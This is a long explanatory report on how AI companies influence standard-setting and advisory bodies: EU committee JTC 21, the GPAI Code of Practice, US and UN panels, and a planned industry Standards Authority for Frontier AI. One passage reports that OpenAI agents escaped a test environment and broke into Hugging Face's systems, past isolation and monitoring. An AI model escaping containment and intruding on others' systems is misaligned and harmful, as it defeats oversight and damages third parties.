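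In its January 2025 reply, the Commission initially acknowledged that industry was still in the majority, which it called a functional feature of highly technical standards. It added that civil society experts were clearly more numerous than for other product safety laws.

A year later the European Commission gave the Ombudsman different figures. JTC 21's inclusiveness group had surveyed members in March 2025 and found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Membership may have changed between the two counts, or company employees may have been less likely to answer. Consultants may also have been classified differently, and as with ANSI's interest categories, the result depends heavily on who does the classifying. If Corporate Europe Observatory had put its 24 consultants with the independents, 62 per cent of its sample would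 have come from outside industry.

Few outsiders can check either count. The questionnaire's results are on an internal platform that requires a login, and the membership list there names the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. Researchers also have no transcripts or disclosures comparable to those used in studies of American drug panels.

### The inclusiveness group and the unpaid experts

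Representatives of small businesses and trade unions proposed the inclusiveness group, which JTC 21 created in January 2023. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads it, and the consumer group ANEC recently became its co-chair. The group meets monthly, publishes a newsletter on AI standards and has proposed ways to widen participation.

EU law gives four organisations, representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, the right to take part in European standard-setting but not to vote. The EU also funds their standards work, including work unrelated to AI. ETUC, which represents workers, receives an average of €366,000 a year for this, and ANEC, which represents consumers, receives €1.37 million. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels. One person from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the committee's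 documents.

These organisations hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small businesses, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Small businesses often have different interests from Microsoft's, particularly over the cost of compliance, but some of them also sell AI, so the working group's leader still represents companies with a commercial interest in the standards.

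### The fight over an international standard

The best evidence of how companies tried to use their position concerns quality management, the procedures a provider follows to make sure its systems comply. ISO and IEC already had an international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. Marta Janczarski, a Microsoft employee, had edited it and was also JTC 21's editor for the European version. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt the international text.

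Adopting an international standard would have been an ordinary step. CEN and CENELEC have agreements to give international standards priority when these meet European needs, and about a third of CEN's standards are direct adoptions from ISO. The companies also had a legitimate reason to want a single set of rules, since following two is expensive. But ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act regulates products. The standard also defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act means risk to people's health, safety and rights. The expert said that the standard's definition would have let companies weigh human rights against profit.

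The companies did not get their way. JTC 21 agreed to review the text line by line and depart from it where the Act required, and the Commission later ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the purpose. European officials sat in on JTC 21's meetings and had a law to compare the draft with, whereas health agencies had largely neglected ISO's tobacco committee.

The dispute still delayed the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that the delay was deliberate, but no document shows that it was. The quality management standard was the first of the AI standards to be finished, so the dispute over it can't be the main reason the others are late.

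The international drafts shape the European ones even without a deliberate campaign. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 were highly similar to ISO/IEC texts. Company representatives had edited six of the seven international standards with a named editor.

### Can a committee write standards for rights?

European standards have long covered matters such as whether a toy burns too easily. Corporate Europe Observatory cites the academics Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who observed that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. An engineer can measure how fast a toy burns, and most people agree that slower is better. But laboratory tests cannot settle how much a recruitment system's error rates may differ between men and women, because that is a question about fairness.

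Natalia Giorgi of ETUC accepts that standards are useful for technical detail but argues that private organisations should not make decisions about fundamental rights. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in the work for a long time, objects that a company could complete every step a standard lists for finding and reducing bias in data and still sell a system that discriminates. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, agrees that standards focused on process make outcomes harder to enforce.

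To apply Giorgi's distinction, a public body could decide how much difference between groups is tolerable, while the committee decides how to measure it. This would take the most obviously political choice away from companies, but the method of measurement can matter just as much, as it did for the EU's tar limits on cigarettes.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and apply rules like those for its own expert groups. Anjinho opened an inquiry that September.

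The European Commission replied that it monitored the work closely. Seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers on JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft standards and found several problems. The Commission would also do the final assessment itself. For earlier standards it had used the consultancy EY, which has clients in the industry and people on JTC 21.

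Members of the Commission's expert groups must declare that they have no conflicts of interest. The Commission explained in its letter that the same rule at JTC 21 would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and the committee would lose expertise it needs. In effect, the Commission accepted that these members have a conflict by its own test and decided that their knowledge justified including them. JTC 21 could keep that expertise and still manage the conflicts. Cancer researchers at IARC hear from specialists with conflicts of interest but don't let them draft the conclusions. JTC 21 could also require members to disclose their employers and clients without losing any engineers.

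The Commission also argued that it could not release the committee's papers. The EU's top court ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in seeing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission said that this applies only after a standard has been cited, and that publishing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (April 2026), Anjinho pointed out that the court had not ruled on drafts or minutes.

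Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises the decision. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of their work was meaningful, but she encouraged it to press them for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. The inquiry examined the Commission's conduct, so the result provides little evidence on whether companies have had too much influence within JTC 21.

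The Commission had already proposed new rules on standard-setting in October. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, the rules would strengthen the duty of European and national bodies to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and add transparency requirements. The European Parliament and national governments have yet to consider them.

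### One standard cited and the duties postponed

CEN and CENELEC approved the quality management standard, EN 18286, in June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC's experts contributed from the start and argued for clear requirements to protect consumers. The Commission then cited the standard, with effect from 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act and that it gives a presumption of compliance with Article 17, on quality management. It gives no such presumption for Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements on risk, data, human oversight and accuracy.

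The late standards have already helped delay part of the law. High-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the amendment's stated reasons include the shortage of standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

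Besides giving providers more time to prepare, each month of delay could leave more systems outside the rules. In general, a high-risk system that is on the market before the new date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives companies a motive to slow the committee down, though those that want legal certainty have a reason to speed it up. Further delay to the standards won't move the new dates unless legislators amend the Act again.

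### The Code of Practice

The EU chose a different method for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their providers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how to meet them. Independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the code. They included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

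Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, but some workshops with the chairs were open only to model providers. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded during the drafting that providers would do most of the work and that the process was at least as friendly to industry as JTC 21. On the first point, it probably underrated the chairs. Providers of general-purpose models had to persuade an academic with no model to sell, whereas a provider's engineer may edit a standard at JTC 21.

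Providers also had power because they could refuse to sign the code, as Meta did when the final version appeared in July 2025. Chairs who wanted the code to have any effect would have had to consider what the largest companies would accept even if no provider had attended a workshop.

The published drafts show at least one change that suited providers. The second draft, from December 2024, listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that providers of the most advanced models had to assess. In the third, from March 2025, the chairs moved it to a list of further risks for providers to consider. There is a legal argument for the change, since the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler systems can discriminate too. The drafts alone can't show whether providers caused the change, because that depends on what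 they asked for in the workshops and what the chairs would have written otherwise.

### The scientific panel

The Act does exclude AI companies from its scientific panel, which advises the Commission's AI Office on general-purpose models. Under Article 68, the panel's experts must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and must publicly declare their interests. The panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level.

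The panel needs technical knowledge as much as JTC 21 does, and companies hold much of the evidence about advanced models. To address this, the Act lets the panel ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. A standards committee has no such power, so it depends more on what companies choose to tell it. The panel's independence in practice will depend partly on how the Commission treats research grants and past employment, because many of the academics who know these models best have worked with the companies that make them.

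## Which government and UN advisory bodies on AI include developers?

The main American and UN advisory bodies on AI have all had members who work for AI companies, unlike the EU's scientific panel. None of these bodies can make rules, so a company could influence policy through them only if officials or legislators accepted their advice.

| Body | Period | Members | AI companies represented include |
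|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Commission on AI | 2018–2021 | 15 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle |
| US AI Safety and Security Board | 2024–January 2025 | 22 at launch | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia |
| US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Members named March 2026 | 13 at first | Nvidia, AMD, Meta, Alphabet, Oracle |
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | 2023–2024 | 39 | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft |
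| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Since February 2026 | 40 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Salesforce |

### What experts say about industry influence

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academics and nine the management of information. The experts worried mainly about missing or weak regulation, and about rules that stress some goals at the expense of others. These findings are expert opinion, and the interviews did not measure how much any of these channels changed a policy.

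An advisory seat can help a company set the agenda and supply information, but a company can also do both without a seat. For example, anyone may comment on a proposed American regulation. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society cited more research and law. The paper therefore found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through comments alone.

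The study counts the sources each group cited but doesn't measure each group's influence. Tran and colleagues cite earlier work which found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Influence through an advisory seat is harder to study because conversations between advisers and officials, unlike these comments, usually aren't public.

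### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in a 2018 defence law to advise on how the United States should develop AI for national security. Its members included Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business; and senior staff from Microsoft and Google. The chair, Eric Schmidt, had been Google's chief executive and remained a technical adviser to its parent company, Alphabet, until 2020.

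CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission, and that he had not publicly disclosed them. It found no indication that he had broken any ethics rule, and his spokesperson said he had complied fully. A former head of the Office of Government Ethics told CNBC that the investments were legal but still a conflict of interest. The commission had also resisted openness, and in June 2020 a federal judge ruled that it had to follow the advisory-committee law, which generally requires open meetings and public records.

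The commission's final report, in March 2021, recommended doubling federal spending on non-military AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also proposed a national computing resource for researchers and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sold cloud computing, so each could hope to supply part of the new resource. Schmidt's investments could gain from higher spending on AI.

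No public evidence shows that a member's stake led to any of these recommendations. Congress had created the commission to help the United States compete in AI, so the commission would probably have asked for more money whoever chaired it. University researchers had also campaigned for the computing resource. When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt founded a private organisation to continue its work, which suggests that a wealthy adviser may have little need for an official seat.

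### The AI Safety and Security Board

The Department of Homeland Security announced its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024, following an order by President Biden, to advise on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and airlines. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia joined. The other members included the heads of Delta Air Lines and the oil company Occidental Petroleum, academics, civil rights leaders and elected officials. Biden's order placed the board under a homeland-security law that lets the secretary exempt advisory committees from the usual requirements on openness and balance.

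The department published the board's main product, a framework of voluntary responsibilities, in November 2024. Under it, for example, developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and infrastructure operators would monitor how the models perform. Developers had an interest in keeping their own duties light and leaving more to their customers. Some of those customers were also on the board and had the opposite interest. In Krishna and Morgan's model, biased advice is most useful when advisers' interests are opposed in this way. There is no public record of who asked for which duty.

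A voluntary framework suited the developers, but the department had no general power to regulate AI models, so it could hardly have written a binding one. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and ended the terms of everyone on the department's advisory committees. The board ended barely two months after the framework was published, so its advice had little time to affect anything.

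### The president's science council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology covers all of science and technology, but AI dominates its members' business interests. R&D World (2026) lists the interests of the first 13 members, whom President Trump named in March 2026.

| Member | Company | AI-related interest |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Nearly 90% of $216 billion in annual revenue came from data centres and AI |
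| Lisa Su | AMD | Record data-centre revenue of $16.6 billion |
| Michael Dell | Dell Technologies | More than $43 billion in unfilled orders for AI servers |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | AI ranking of advertisements, and heavy spending on AI infrastructure |
| Sergey Brin | Alphabet | Cloud revenue up 48% in a quarter on AI demand |
| Larry Ellison, Safra Catz | Oracle | AI infrastructure partnership with OpenAI worth over $300 billion in five years |
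| Marc Andreessen | Andreessen Horowitz | Investments in OpenAI, Mistral and xAI |
| Fred Ehrsam | Paradigm | Fund for cryptocurrency and AI |
| Jacob DeWitte | Oklo | Nuclear power deal with Meta for data centres |
| Bob Mumgaard | Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Data centres' growing demand for electricity |
| David Friedberg | The Production Board | Invests mainly in farming technology and biotechnology |
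| John Martinis | Qolab | Quantum computing |

Bloomberg estimated the combined wealth of Brin, Zuckerberg, Ellison, Dell and Huang at $874 billion on 30 March. Their secondary interests are clearly large. The last two members in the table have much less direct interests. DeWitte's stake in Oklo was worth about $513 million, and its value partly depends on whether AI companies keep building data centres.

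R&D World reports that Martinis was the only academic among the council's 13 members, whereas 20 of the 30 members under Biden belonged to the National Academies. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, said that nearly every member had a direct financial stake in the policies the council advises on. Google, Meta and Nvidia had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration.

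The administration bases its case for appointing practitioners on the view that bureaucratic barriers slow technology down. Under the January 2025 order that re-established the council, it is meant to unite leading people from academia, industry and government. Someone who builds chips or reactors probably knows better than most academics which permits cause delays. But that person also profits if the permits disappear, and is a less obvious choice to advise on subjects such as medical research or the safety of AI products.

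The usual legal safeguards do little to prevent such conflicts. The main federal conflict-of-interest law applies to "particular matters", such as a contract or a rule for one industry, so members can usually advise on broad national policy whatever shares they own. Committees must also be "fairly balanced", but agencies have wide discretion in applying that rule.

R&D World reported soon after the appointments that the council's first recommendations were due within 90 days. It is unclear whether the council has published any, so we can't yet compare them with its members' holdings. A recommendation that helped Nvidia or Oracle would also be hard to trace to their executives. Deborah Stine, who staffed the council under President Obama, says it typically reflects the priorities of the president who appoints it. A president who already favours fast AI development may appoint executives who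 agree with him, then adopt the policies he would have chosen without them.

### The UN's policy advisers

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened the High-level Advisory Body in October 2023 to propose ways for countries to govern AI together. Its members served in a personal capacity. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, was one of its two co-chairs. Members also included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Natasha Crampton, who led Microsoft's work on responsible AI.

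The advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The General Assembly later created both. The advisory body did not yet recommend an international agency with enforcement powers. This omission can't simply be attributed to the members from AI companies. Companies that disliked regulation had reason to welcome it, but so did governments that didn't want a UN regulator, and OpenAI's leaders had themselves suggested in May 2023 that the most powerful AI would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

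In July 2026 the UN's telecommunications agency helped set up another body, the AI for Good Global Commission, which has closer ties to industry. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, co-chairs it with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and its first members included Amazon's chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Common Dreams. The commission is separate from the scientific panel, though Salesforce's chief scientist sits on the panel.

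### The scientific panel's rules

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The panel covers only non-military uses and may not prescribe policy. Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest when nominated, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. An earlier UN draft (2025) only encouraged disclosure, though it specified "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The next draft made disclosure compulsory but dropped those words.

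The resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. It also does not specify who should examine them or set any rule for recusal. Company employees can join, but UN staff can't, and no more than two members may share an employer or other affiliation. The post is unpaid, according to the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*, so most members presumably depend on their usual employers for income.

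Governments had stricter options for the UN's AI panel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended that the main committee's experts have no direct ties to industry or government. It would have allowed up to three experts with industry ties in each working group, so the panel could still use their knowledge. CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that the UN panels on climate and biodiversity each had a plenary of governments to adopt procedures, including conflict-of-interest rules. For the AI panel, governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead.

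At a General Assembly meeting in June 2026, the EU asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, since many members had ties to large technology companies and AI laboratories. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) records the reply by Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio. She named four safeguards for its independence: a diverse membership, members serving as individuals, collective drafting and continued engagement with every region. None of these would require a member to leave a discussion about an employer's products.

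### Employees, grants and indirect links

The UN's *Panel Members* shows that five of the panel's 40 members work for companies the panel assesses. Joëlle Barral leads AI research at Google DeepMind, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce, and Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank that develops AI. Several other members have founded smaller firms, including Román Orús of Multiverse Computing and Vukosi Marivate of Lelapa AI. Members serve as individuals, and Guterres described them as "independent of any government, company, or institution" when he presented the list in February 2026.

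An expert can have both state and commercial ties. When the Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States objected to the whole selection as "nontransparent", the Philippine Daily Inquirer reports.

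Grants are much harder to check. A professor on the UN's list may have a research grant from an AI company, but the list gives only short biographies. Some public money can be traced. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that the British government gave notice in 2025 of a £720,000 no-bid contract for Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. The first reason it gave was Bengio's role as chair of the International AI Safety Report, which the government had commissioned. Ressa told the General Assembly that this report was an important source for the UN panel. Bengio therefore has an interest in how the panel treats his earlier work, though this interest involves scientific reputation and government funding, not money from AI companies.

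The most serious public allegation concerns indirect links to developers. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on 25 September 2026 that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts".

Readers can't confirm or rule out such links from the UN's documents, which don't include the members' declarations, but they can confirm at least one from other public information. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. Its early donors included the investor Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy co-founded by Eric Schmidt, another early Anthropic investor. This tie is weaker than a salary from Anthropic would be, since Anthropic itself didn't make these donations.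 But LawZero depends partly on people who could profit from Anthropic's success, and readers of the panel's reports might reasonably want to know that.

Acknowledging a conflict is also less damaging than it sounds, because the resolution anticipates that members will have conflicts and requires them to disclose them. Whether anyone at the UN reads the declarations and acts on them matters more. The UN's *FAQ* lists only disclosure and service in a personal capacity as safeguards of impartiality.

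The panel's donors raise a similar problem. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, note that the panel's July report names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which is funded by technology wealth, as donors, but gives no amounts or conditions and includes no declarations of interest by members. They stress that this is not evidence of capture, and recommend published declarations and a standing committee with recusal rules. Other bodies already go further. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of experts' declarations, while the UN climate panel keeps its declarations confidential but has a standing committee to review them.

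### Has the panel gone easy on AI companies?

The published work of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI doesn't look like the product of a captured body. The panel's *Preliminary Report* warns above all that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also warns about the concentration of AI power, as Tech Policy Press' otherwise critical article *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* acknowledges.

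In September the panel examined an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's finding that network isolation, monitoring and response had all failed. The membership list includes no current OpenAI employees, and some members work for OpenAI's competitors, so a harsh assessment of OpenAI is only modest evidence of independence. But Bengio also said the incident raised serious questions about how AI agents in general are trained, and those questions apply to the competitors too.

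Some of the UN panel's wording might suit developers. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it, which makes them seem less responsible for harm. He traces this shift through official definitions since 2019, well before the panel existed, so a member from Google or Meta is unlikely to have introduced it. But he also quotes a passage in the panel's report that attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions.

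Tucker and colleagues observe that the report relies heavily on evidence from developers, even though it warns that developers assess their own systems. A panel without industry members might have had the same difficulty, because companies hold much of the data. Tucker and colleagues also think the report pays too much attention to catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, and they link this to the research interests of prominent members. Those interests are mostly intellectual, so a rule aimed at company money would not affect them.

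A member with a conflict of interest would have the best chance of influencing the panel during drafting. In UN Transcripts, Bengio explains that members ranked and chose their own working groups, and that a smaller group of volunteers made urgent editorial decisions. Ressa said that agreement among 40 people pushes a text towards the centre, so the report represents "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Under those conditions, any member who persistently objected to a finding could get it softened, whether that member was an employee of an AI company or a cautious professor with no ties to one.

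Ressa also said that dissent stays visible, but Tucker and colleagues found only a general statement in the report that no member endorses every point. Readers can't tell who objected to which finding, or whether an earlier draft was stronger. Researchers have compared members with and without industry ties on American drug panels. To do the same for the UN panel, they would need its drafts, its members' objections and their declarations of interest.

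## What would an AI standards authority founded by developers look like?

In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a body that would write testing standards for frontier AI and certify the auditors who check developers. It would resemble FINRA, the brokers' regulator, more than any of the AI panels. A member of a UN panel, for example, can influence a report but can't decide how a company tests its models. Under the first version of the plan, the US government would have supervised the body.

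### The Hassabis proposal

The plan started with Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. On 14 July 2026, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he predicted that AI with all the cognitive abilities of a human was probably a few years away. He called for an American standards body to test the most capable models before release. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days beforehand. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. According to TechCentral, the dangers the body would test for are cyberattacks, biological risks, and deception or other risky behaviour by AI agents.

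The body would also decide whom it regulated. It would set benchmarks and update them regularly, and any organisation whose model reached the thresholds would count as a "frontier lab", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’*. The rules would apply to foreign models and to open ones, which anyone can download, but start-ups and universities with less capable models would be exempt.

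Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the funding, because the body would have to attract leading technical staff and pay for computing power. Independent technical experts would hold a majority of the board seats, and representatives of industry, government and open-source developers would hold the rest. Much would depend on who appointed the experts, which the plan left unresolved. An independence requirement as strict as FINRA's could exclude many of the people who know how to test advanced models.

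The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the proposal within a day. They had a commercial reason to want predictable oversight. In June the US commerce secretary had put two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch. Anthropic had to disable both worldwide and restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules or protocol. Published tests might make such an interruption less likely, although TechCentral notes that the government would keep its export-control powers.

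### How the government dropped out

According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Bloomberg reported three days after Hassabis published his essay that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that officials drafted an executive order, but it failed to win enough support inside the administration.

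*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same events, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed the federal plan. Both had interests at stake, since Meta competes with the three companies and Nvidia sells chips to all of them. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. So the developers behind the new authority had wanted government oversight, which two other companies helped to stop.

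On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of early December 2026, no reliable source had reported its launch.

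### Its reported tasks and candidates

The three companies haven't published a charter, so what is known of the authority comes from people who spoke to The Information. According to 李, it would:

- support outside testing of models before release;
- write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made;
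- certify independent auditors and the organisations they work for.

Certifying auditors could give the founders their most lasting influence. An auditor that needs a certificate from a body its clients control has a reason not to offend those clients, even if none of them ever threatens it.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this work, but some members thought it might lack the resources to keep up and wanted to add tests. They had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

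The group had discussed several people for the top posts, including Sriram Krishnan, who had advised President Trump on AI until June; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not formally approached some of them, and it was unclear whether all were still under consideration.

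Some of the candidates would have conflicts of interest themselves. Christiano would advise on standards for a company that his foundation helps to govern. METR might want the authority's certificate, so Barnes could be helping to write rules that her organisation would have to meet. Either could give up their other post or withdraw from particular decisions. But these overlaps suggest that few people have the necessary expertise and are also fully independent of both the developers and their auditors.

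### Money, powers and members

The authority's funding isn't settled, but without government backing it would probably depend on its founders for money. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it can usually anger one without risking much of its income. If three companies funded the AI authority equally, it would lose a third of its income when one left, and its staff could have that in mind even if no founder threatened to leave.

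No law requires a developer to join the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, whereas brokers can't easily leave FINRA. The authority's founders have not set out its enforcement powers. It could perhaps publish a failed test result or withhold a certificate. Either would hurt a developer if customers, insurers or governments insisted on the certificate, as many building insurers insist on compliance with the electrical code. Otherwise, the developer could release the model anyway.

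The founders have also not decided how membership would work. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be assessed in the first round, though they could come under the standards later if their models become capable enough. They might then have to follow rules that their competitors wrote without them. The founders could reduce this problem by giving later members a say in the thresholds.

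### Should developers write the rules?

Supporters of self-regulation rely mainly on developers' expertise. Trump told reporters in September that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they were so complex. People able to test frontier models are also scarce and increasingly work in the private sector, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, which is much more cautious about industry control. This is a reason to have developers' engineers design tests, but it doesn't explain why their employers should also control the budget or certify the auditors.

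Speed is a better argument for a private body. Hassabis wanted his version to start operating before the end of 2026, whereas most measures in the strongest bill before Congress would take 18 months to start. Developers could agree on a form for reporting incidents long before legislators did. They might also find it easier to revise tests as models changed. But a quick standard is useful only if companies follow it even when doing so is expensive.

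Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, and argued in a June essay that it should have legal power to block unsafe models. His company's part in the private plan is consistent with this, since he could regard the authority as a stopgap. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, is more sceptical of stopgaps. TechCentral quotes his view that a standard nobody has to follow is "only a suggestion", and his warning that a process limited to the companies can let governments appear to be doing something. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry safety group that the same three companies founded with Microsoft, similarly complained to The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up another organisation.

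Even a good test needs someone to act on the result. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Zvi quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who objected that Hassabis had "no plan for what to do" once a model proved dangerous. This is a little unfair to the original proposal, which would eventually have required models to pass the tests before release in the United States. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the body could also have coordinated an industry-wide slowdown. The objection applies better to the private version, because an authority without legal power would have to persuade competitors to stop together, even though each could gain by continuing while the others waited.

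Smaller competitors worry, conversely, that the authority would be too powerful. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports.

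Gomez has an interest too, because Cohere would benefit from lighter rules or a role in the authority. But the concern is reasonable, and manufacturers have used private standards against rivals. A requirement that costs every developer the same amount is a much heavier burden for a small company than for Google. The authority could also require security measures or release procedures that only a company keeping its model on its own servers can follow, which would exclude open models without an explicit ban. Some of these rules might still be justified, since a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. An exemption for start-ups would help them only until their models reached the threshold.

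### Keeping industry money away from the standards

The Council on Foreign Relations proposal doesn't reject the FINRA model, but would split its work into three parts: writing specifications, building infrastructure and evaluating models. It argues that no money from an AI company should pay for writing the specifications, which define what counts as "safe" and "tested". Industry could instead fund shared testing tools that every evaluator could use, through an engineering body such as MLCommons.

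This proposal applies its strictest rule to defining "safe", where a small bias would do the most damage. If a company influences one evaluation, one result may be wrong, but a lenient definition affects every later evaluation, including those by people with no ties to the company. Shared tools carry less risk because other engineers can check whether they work, although a developer that builds the testing software may know its weak points.

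Neutral funding may be hard to find. Congress could provide it, but the federal plan has already stalled once. Private donors could too, but some of the largest donors to AI safety work were early investors in Anthropic, the same kind of indirect tie that raised questions about the UN's scientific panel. Even with neutral funding, the people writing the specifications would need developers' knowledge, so they would still have to consult company engineers and decide how much to believe.

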